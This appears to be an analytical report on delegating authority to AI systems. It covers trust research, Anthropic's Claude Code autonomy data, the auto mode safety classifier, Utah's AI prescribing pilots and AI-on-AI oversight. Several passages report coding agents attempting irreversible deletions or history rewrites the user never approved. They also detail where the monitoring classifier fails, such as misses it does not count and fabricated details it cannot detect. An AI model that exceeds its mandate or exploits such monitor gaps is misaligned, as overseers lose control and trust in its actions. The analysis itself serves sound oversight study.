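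Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. It worked only on certain motorways in suitable weather and at up to 60 km/h, a limit Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h in Germany. The company said it would accept liability if a fault in the system caused a crash while the car was driving itself.

In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, at least for the time being, because demand was moderate and the system was expensive to develop. Mercedes concentrated instead on Level 2 systems that can handle more kinds of road. The reported reasons don't show that the company regretted its promise on liability.

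Drive Pilot's narrow limits probably explain much of the weak demand. A driver who usually travels at 120 km/h on a clear motorway could rarely have used it, even with complete trust in it. With IDx-DR, plenty of patients need the test, but clinics have trouble paying for it and fitting it into their work. Both manufacturers accepted some liability, but this wasn't enough to make either product widely used.

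With the remaining Level 2 systems, the car may do almost all the steering and braking, but the driver is legally responsible for noticing its mistakes. A carmaker can therefore automate more of a journey, on more roads, while taking on less liability than it would for a slow trip through a traffic jam at Level 3.

### Who takes the blame

Such a driver can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

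One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Operators made serious mistakes, and much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel had given them misleading information about the valve.

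In a later, less clear-cut case, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Only the driver faced criminal charges, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Federal investigators also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention.

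Blame can also give an organisation a reason to keep a human role that achieves very little. Suppose a lender's system makes 100 errors a year, each causing 2,000 in harm. If the system decides alone, the lender pays for all the harm, which comes to 200,000. The lender could instead pay a reviewer 40,000 to sign off every decision. The reviewer has too many files to check properly and catches only five errors, but the signature lets the lender avoid paying for half the harm from the other 95. The lender then pays 95,000 for errors and 40,000 for the reviewer, a total of 135,000.

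The review saves the lender 65,000 but prevents only 10,000 of harm. The rest of the saving comes at the expense of the reviewer or the applicants. An organisation can therefore benefit financially from a review that barely protects anyone, which adds a financial argument to Green's objection to oversight rules. The lender also has no reason to openly let the system decide alone, even if the decisions would be almost the same.

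The incentive disappears if the lender has to pay for every error whether or not someone signed the file. Keeping the same reviewer would then cost 230,000 a year, compared with 200,000 for letting the system decide alone. The reviewer would have to catch at least 20 errors to justify the salary. The lender would therefore have to give the reviewer enough time to read the files or admit that the system makes the decisions.

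## How trust changes the authority people give AI

Two loan officers with the same employer, files and software may use the software differently. One accepts most of its recommendations, while the other works through every case again. This may be partly because the first officer trusts the software more.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, a distinction that *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) takes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). People can have one without the other. For example, Polish job counsellors rarely changed the results of profiling software that many job centres considered useless, probably because they were short of time and worried about their supervisors. Trust affects how much authority a system exercises only by influencing reliance. Lee and See argue that it does so especially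 when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully.

Calibration is how well people's trust in a system, and their resulting reliance on it, match what the system can do. Lee and See describe two calibration failures, *misuse* (relying on automation when it isn't suitable) and *disuse* (rejecting it when it is). Misuse can give a system more authority than it was granted, while disuse can leave its granted authority unused.

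Good calibration requires people to match their trust to how well the system handles each type of case. Suppose a lender's system makes the right decision for 98% of salaried applicants but only 70% of self-employed ones, while an officer working alone is right for 85% of both. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed, the officer alone gets 850 decisions right and the system alone gets 924. An officer who follows the system for salaried applicants and decides the other cases personally gets 954 right.

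*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that in experiments, people and AI together did no better on average than the better of the two alone. The results varied by task, but they suggest that people often can't tell which of a system's answers to accept.

### Losing trust after seeing mistakes

The best-known evidence of disuse comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In its first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done, using details from their applications such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

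Some participants first saw the model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. Others made their own predictions and saw the results, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. Choosing the model would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it than those who had not.

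Across five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's results and the human results saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing their own mistakes didn't discourage people from relying on their own judgement in the same way. In the first experiment, participants who had seen neither set of results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.63 among those who had seen both. Their confidence in themselves was about 2.7 in both groups.

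*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one explanation, which is that people expect machines to be perfect and so treat any error as a sign that the whole system is faulty. The participants had good reason to lose some confidence in the model, because its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average. But they were wrong to rely on their own predictions instead, which were off by about 27.

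A follow-up by the same team, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly. The right to override a system can therefore increase its authority in practice. An officer who may change a recommended loan by up to 5% might accept a system they would otherwise ignore, which would then determine most of the amount. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites other research suggesting that people are less averse to an algorithm that learns from its mistakes.

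### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone in an experiment received the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues then calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

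In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice that he weighed 163 pounds. On average, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's. People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice when they predicted how popular songs would be, and even whether one stranger would find another attractive. Academics who study decision-making had expected people to prefer human advice in the attraction experiment.

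People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of them, picked at random. To be most accurate, participants should have adopted the algorithm's answer completely, or moved their own estimates halfway towards the single person's. They moved only 34% of the way towards the algorithm's answer and 24% of the way towards the person's, so they gave the algorithm more weight but fell further short of the best strategy with it.

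Logg and colleagues found that experts gave less weight than the public to advice of any kind. They compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on questions such as whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. When both groups received an algorithm's advice, the professionals mostly ignored it and made less accurate forecasts than the public. Relying less on advice can help when a system is wrong. Very experienced radiologists, for example, were less likely than beginners to follow an AI's mistaken reading of a mammogram. A lender that appoints its most experienced staff to review an AI's advice may therefore catch more of the system's errors but also reject more of its good advice.

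### What reconciles the two results

The two sets of experiments differ mainly in whether people had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues, whose participants hadn't, point out that people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. People could therefore give a new system too much authority at first and too little after its first obvious mistake, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

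People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues had people choose whose estimate would determine their pay. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed a similar pattern. This could cause friction at work, because a manager compares a system with other people's judgement, while the staff who have to use it compare it with their own.

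The type of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined the results of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, to try to reconcile the conflicting findings. It concluded that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and that the task doesn't need a personal approach. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it can match or beat people at the diagnosis. People can also disagree about how personal a task is. For example, a recruiter may see sorting résumés as impersonal, while an applicant sees it as very personal.

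*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that as a task gets harder, people rely more on algorithms relative to advice from other people. In two experiments on clinical decisions, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that participants took longer to evaluate advice from AI than from a human, and apparently needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting it. Such caution could be useful in a reviewer if it leads to more checking and not just delay.

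On average, people seem slightly averse to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers' responses and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the size depends heavily on the setting, what researchers call the AI and how they run the study. Researchers also disagree on what counts as aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably better, while others use it for any general dislike of algorithms. A loan officer who ignores a bad system would be averse only on the second definition.

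### How Claude Code users hand over authority

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and involved a single kind of answer, so they provide little evidence of how trust develops when people work with the same AI agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers longer use. It analyses records from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from other companies' products that use Anthropic's models.

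By default, Claude Code at the time asked users to approve every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could turn these prompts off and let the agent approve all its own actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

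Turning off approval prompts increases the authority users grant an agent, but it may increase the authority the agent exercises much less, because users already approve nearly all prompts. If a user was approving prompts without reading them, the new setting just formalizes that lack of review.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching it and stepping in when necessary. In the terms used for weapons, this is a move from in the loop to on the loop.

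This is plausible, but the same figures could arise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. The second rate is higher because interrupting is then their main way to intervene. If the share of turns without approval prompts rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%. Anthropic could check this by comparing new and experienced users who have the same approval setting.

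Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, users corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information. In another 17%, they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns. The figures don't show how many turns needed a correction, so they can't establish whether users relied on the agent too much or too little.

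The comparison is also weak because new and experienced users may be different kinds of people. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent work alone from the start. Following the same people over time would separate that initial willingness from growing trust.

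The pattern seems similar in other companies' products. Anthropic had Claude estimate whether a person was involved in each of almost a million actions its models took in these products. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so people may supervise an agent least closely on the tasks where its mistakes are hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

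These labels are less reliable than the records of interruptions. Anthropic's staff checked some of them and found that Claude was almost always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true shares with human involvement are therefore probably lower. But the labels would miss any review that a customer might do later, in a part of its system that Anthropic can't see.

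Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The low quality of many approvals supports the first claim. But Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions. Most of its evidence also comes from software, where a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A loan officer can't test a refusal that way, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

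### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic also claims a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its main evidence is that the longest turns became longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

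Anthropic argues that if the models' ability alone determined how long they worked, the longest turns should have jumped whenever it released a new model. They grew steadily instead, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with work it could already do. But the steady growth could also have come from users switching to new models gradually, or from Anthropic's continual improvements to the product.

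The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work, and that the number of users had doubled by mid-February. New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users don't change how they work. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, and newcomers then double the number of turns but give the agent only short tasks. One turn in 2,000 now lasts that long, so the 99.9th percentile falls. A change in who was using the product could also explain part of the earlier rise.

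Time is also a poor measure of authority. Anthropic offers a version of one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of producing output, the faster version would finish it in 18 minutes. The agent would appear less autonomous even though it had made the same decisions.

Anthropic compares the longest turns, at 45 minutes, with an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. An agent that did five hours of human work in 45 minutes would match both figures and have no unused ability. METR's tests also involve no real consequences, and a developer might sensibly refuse to hand over a task with an even chance of failing. Anthropic says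 that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest an overhang of unused ability.

Anthropic's internal figures are better evidence because they include results. From August to December 2025, employees gave Claude Code more freedom, cutting their average interventions per session from 5.4 to 3.3, and its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the agent was also improving. The figures therefore don't show whether the agent's authority kept pace with its ability or lagged behind.

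Later figures from OpenAI suggest that people are partly right to withhold autonomy from AI. People intervened in more than half of the longer research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and some of those interventions probably prevented a failure.

A direct test would randomly assign similar users to different approval settings, then compare how much of the agent's work they had to redo and how many serious accidents occurred. If users with fewer approval prompts did no worse on either measure, the models could have handled more autonomy. Without such a test, Anthropic's claim is plausible for routine programming but unproven for most other work.

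### Limits that developers build in

Users who trust an agent can give it only as much authority as its design allows. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied how developers set these limits, using interviews with 20 teams and a survey covering 86 agents in regular or trial use. Of the agents whose developers answered the question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for much longer.

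Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It works through each task alone but can't change the plan. Another agent investigates software faults and writes reports but has no permission to change the live system, so even an engineer who trusted it completely would still have to make the repair. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment with rigorous automatic checks.

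Developers told Pan and colleagues that they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs were slow. Their biggest difficulty overall was reliability, which is also easier to achieve in short runs. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the error, an agent completes ten steps 82% of the time but 50 steps only 36% of the time.

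These findings support Anthropic's observation that deployed agents do less on their own than they could, but suggest a different reason. The developers knew their systems well and deliberately gave up some capability to keep control. Some of the apparent overhang may therefore be good calibration. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice and isn't necessarily a temporary fix.

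The study covers many companies and more than one AI provider, but it relies on reports from developers, many of whom came from the researchers' own professional networks. It also ended in November 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Pan and colleagues say that their percentages aren't fixed estimates of how common each practice is. If developers were mainly worried about reliability, they should have loosened the limits as models became more reliable. Repeating the survey could check whether they did.

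### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also limit its own authority by asking the user what to do. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Only some of these stops are a sign of restraint. In 35% of cases, Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval before acting. In these cases, Claude returned a decision to the user. In another 12%, Claude needed a password or other access, so it probably couldn't have continued.

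An agent's questions are useful if they cover the decisions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, would get 60 wrong without help, and asks the user about 100 of the 1,000. If it recognises its own uncertainty well, those 100 might include 40 of the errors, so the user could prevent two-thirds of the errors by considering a tenth of the decisions. If its questions were unrelated to its errors, the 100 would include only about six. Anthropic says that asking more on harder tasks suggests Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The company could test this by comparing how often Claude would have been wrong when it asked with how often it was wrong when it didn't.

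Even a well-calibrated agent will sometimes be confident and wrong, and it won't stop to ask about those decisions. A user who gets sensible questions about small matters may assume that the agent would also ask about large ones, and no longer watch the rest of its work. Anthropic therefore describes stopping to ask as an addition to permission systems and human oversight, which don't depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong.

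Developers could also have incentives to make agents ask fewer questions. Tests of how well an agent works without help give no credit for a good question, and users who want to leave an agent running may find questions annoying. An agent trained to score well on these tests or to satisfy these users could learn to ask less without becoming any more reliable.

### Basing authority on a track record

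Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes that organisations set an AI's authority themselves, based mainly on evidence about its performance and not on how confident it claims to be. In his model, the final decision is a weighted average:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × recommendation of an established method.

The organisation ignores the AI when α is 0 and follows it completely when α is 1. Suppose an investment firm's usual method recommends holding 50% of a fund in shares and its AI recommends 80%. With α at 0.3, the fund would hold 59%. The firm raises α as evidence of the AI's reliability builds up and lowers it when that evidence weakens or the risks grow. One bad forecast shouldn't cause the kind of collapse in trust Dietvorst and colleagues observed, because the firm would weigh it against the AI's whole record.

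Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulations. His policy scored highest when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high, but a policy that quickly returned to the established method did best when the AI was consistently poor. The scores measure how well each policy met goals defined in the model, and he tested the approach on simulated and historical market data, not in a working organisation.

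A lender would find this harder than an investment firm, since it can't approve 30% of a loan application. It could instead let the system decide only small loans at first, then larger ones as its record improves. But that record would be incomplete, because the lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could find that out only by lending to some of them.

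## Replacing case-by-case approval with automated checks and sampling

When people approve nearly everything a system proposes, an organisation can try to make them more careful or stop asking them about each case. Anthropic took the second approach with its coding agent, Claude Code, which originally needed the user's approval for every file change and command. In March 2026 the company began to offer "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change.

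Auto mode formally gives the agent authority it already had in practice whenever users approved prompts without reading them. Unlike turning the prompts off, it also adds a check that doesn't depend on the user's attention.

### How auto mode works

The reviewing model is a classifier that allows or blocks each action it receives. Many actions skip this review because fixed permission rules already allow them. These rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can undo a bad change. Users can add narrow rules, for instance to let the agent run a program that tidies up code. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files elsewhere, go to the classifier before they take effect.

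Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same information more carefully. It compares the action with more than twenty kinds of prohibited behaviour, a few exceptions, and what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

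After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

Adding the second stage reduces interruptions but also makes the system less safe. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Because there were so few cases, the true rate for the full system could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

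### The safety case

Anthropic argues that case-by-case approval had mostly stopped working. Users approved 97% of approval prompts, and experienced users were more likely to turn them off. By June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had rules that let it run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so many of these users gained a check they had lacked.

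The strongest evidence comes from the experiment with 1,053 planted commands, in which testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how the two sets of decisions overlap.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands (11%), and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a person who reviews as these testers did would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier misses may be harder for people to spot too, though six cases are too few to be sure.

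This experiment compared the classifier with people clicking through a stream of routine prompts. Anthropic reports no test against a better form of human review, such as having a person review only the actions that the first stage flags. That person would see about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, and might read those properly. The experiment is good evidence for replacing careless approval, but it doesn't show that an automated check beats the best review people could provide.

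Anthropic partly concedes this. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic collected some of the 52 dangerous actions because an employee had refused them. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Asking the user would help most in these cases, because they could settle the question in seconds.

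Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't say how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If monitoring flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions, about six flagged manual sessions and seven flagged auto sessions would contain such harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Outside testers also attacked auto mode, and Anthropic used some of their results to strengthen it.

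### The productivity case

The productivity argument for automated checks is separate from the safety argument. Anthropic says that users at team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that usually need a colleague's review. An automated check could be worth having for safety even if it saved no time, and a gain in output isn't evidence of safety, since turning off every check would probably increase output too.

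The 25% increase in pull requests may also overstate what auto mode achieved. Teams that adopted it early may have been more productive already, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the code was. More pull requests also leave less time for each review. A colleague who used to spend 20 minutes on each one now has 16 if their total reviewing time stays the same.

People still review the finished work. At the robotics company Nuro, agents run overnight and engineers review the agents' pull requests in the morning. This review can stop bad code from reaching customers, but it comes too late if an agent has already deleted a database.

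### Utah's staged withdrawal of doctors

Utah is removing human approval in steps. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which its app prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their face and give their medical history, and the app rates the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot excludes severe acne, oral drugs and patients with certain risks, such as pregnancy.

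For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* reports a weekly check, while HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. Every prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, so a clinician could appear responsible for a decision they never saw.

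Utah had already tried a similar plan for prescription renewals, run by Doctronic and covering 192 drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, when the pilot was still in its first stage, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since started an independent review.

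### What should trigger each step

A patient count measures how much people have used a system, not how well it worked. Suppose Nolla's app makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200, and physicians recognise every mistake they see. There is still a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Even if 500 patients passed without a serious mistake, physicians could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

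Sampling finds rare mistakes slowly. If the app writes 300 prescriptions a month, about 1 in 200 contains a serious mistake, and a physician checks 30, the physician has a 14% chance of seeing a serious mistake each month. Finding the first would take about seven months on average. The state therefore also needs information that doesn't depend on the sample. Nolla has to report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, and patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

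Nolla must also report how often physicians agree with its app. Agreement is useful evidence only if the physicians judge independently, and a disagreement doesn't show who was right. A better trigger for reducing oversight would combine a minimum number of patients with a maximum rate of serious mistakes, as judged by physicians who assess the photographs before seeing the app's choice. HealthDay reports that the companies in two newer pilots need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. This gives someone outside the company a chance to examine the results before each step.

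Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose "graduated authority" in their framework for delegating tasks to AI agents. New or unreliable agents would face spending caps and compulsory supervision, while agents with a good record would work with little intervention. They warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. Nolla's app handles an easy task by design, so success with creams for adults would be weak evidence that it could handle harder ones. The company would need separate evidence to extend the service to patients from the age of 13, as its medical adviser hopes to do, or to offer birth control, which it is exploring.

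They also want the amount of human attention to depend on the task. Routine, low-risk work should run smoothly, while uncertain or unexpected cases should require a person to intervene or justify a decision. For some work, such as processing financial transactions or handling health data, they propose minimum checks that no company could drop to save time or money. One such minimum would be a rule that physicians always check at least 10% of prescriptions.

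### What should reverse a step

In the same framework, an agent keeps its permissions only while it continues to meet the required standard. An automatic "circuit breaker" withdraws them if the agent's record suddenly worsens or monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. If a task fails without lasting harm, another agent can retry it, but an irreversible failure in critical work should stop the task or bring in a person.

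Under this approach, a run of patients with dry skin might justify a larger sample in Utah, and one dangerous prescription could justify a return to advance approval. A major update to the app should probably also move it back a stage, because its record would come from an earlier version.

Claude Code's automatic reversal is narrower. If 0.4% of harmless actions trigger a block, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to produce twenty false alarms. A return to manual approval therefore probably means that the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't or the classifier has misinterpreted the task. But dangerous actions that the classifier allows don't count towards the limit, so it could fail repeatedly without triggering a reversal. An organisation that relies on auto mode could test the classifier by occasionally planting dangerous commands, and tighten its settings if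 the classifier misses too many.

Returning to manual approval also helps only if manual approval worked before. The user who must decide may not have followed the session and, according to Anthropic's own evidence, is likely to approve whatever comes next. Manual approval does at least stop the agent until someone responds.

People outside the company can also press for a reversal. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). HealthDay reports that the board said nobody had consulted it and that the pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met with the board before Nolla was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

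An expiry date makes reversal easier, because the authority lapses unless someone renews it. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lasts 12 months. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant such an agreement. But renewal may become a formality if thousands of patients depend on the service by the time the agreement expires.

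### When one AI oversees another

Auto mode uses one Claude model to check another, so the two may miss the same problems. Anthropic partly addresses this by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations. The agent therefore can't get an action approved by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. But the classifier also can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

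*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does about subjects such as air pollution, but those agencies may drift from the aims it set. People who let AI systems help govern other AI systems face the same gap in knowledge and the same risk of drift. Caputo accepts that relying on someone else's expertise is often sensible and that constant interference would waste it. But an agency that defines its own aims may stop serving its purpose. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended a doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' reading of the laws that give them power. Similarly, an AI agent shouldn't decide how far its own authority extends, and auto mode's default rules block the agent from changing its own permission settings.

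Congress must also give an agency a clear principle to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might keep some decisions about AI for themselves, or at least closely direct them, such as the level of risk at which a company must act and the military use of autonomous AI. An AI could do more of the work on other questions, such as how to divide safety testers' time between risks, with a person approving any very large shift. Auto mode also reserves some decisions for people. By default, the classifier must never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

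Administrative law also gives people affected by a rule a chance to comment before it takes effect, which Caputo thinks improves decisions and makes them more legitimate. Auto mode largely lacks this. Anthropic writes the default rules and customers can adjust them, but the owner of a website that the agent might damage has no say. Utah's licensing board at least provides some outside expertise, though it doesn't represent patients.

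Judges often can't tell whether an agency got a technical question right, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification invented later. Caputo proposes similar duties for AI systems, but this is the hardest of Caputo's lessons to apply. Data & Society warns that AI models' accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic apparently shares some of this distrust, since it withholds such accounts from its classifier. Caputo hopes that research on how models work internally will eventually provide better evidence than courts get from agencies. Until then, records of an agent's actions are a safer basis for review than its own explanation of them.

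### What after-the-fact review can miss

Data & Society argues that a person in the loop can oversee an AI system only if they know what it can do, can see clearly what it is doing, can control its behaviour, and have time to intervene. Developers tend to provide control and time, through pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect users' understanding of what the system can do and is doing, and a user who can't tell what an agent has done won't know when to press pause.

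The argument draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer.

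A physician who samples prescriptions could make the same mistake. If the app misreads a photograph but happens to choose a reasonable cream, checking only the prescription won't reveal the misreading, and the next one may matter more. The physician would have to reassess the photograph as well.

Checking the process takes much longer, though. In another example, five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take almost half an hour just to read at 250 words a minute. Data & Society therefore wants developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it.

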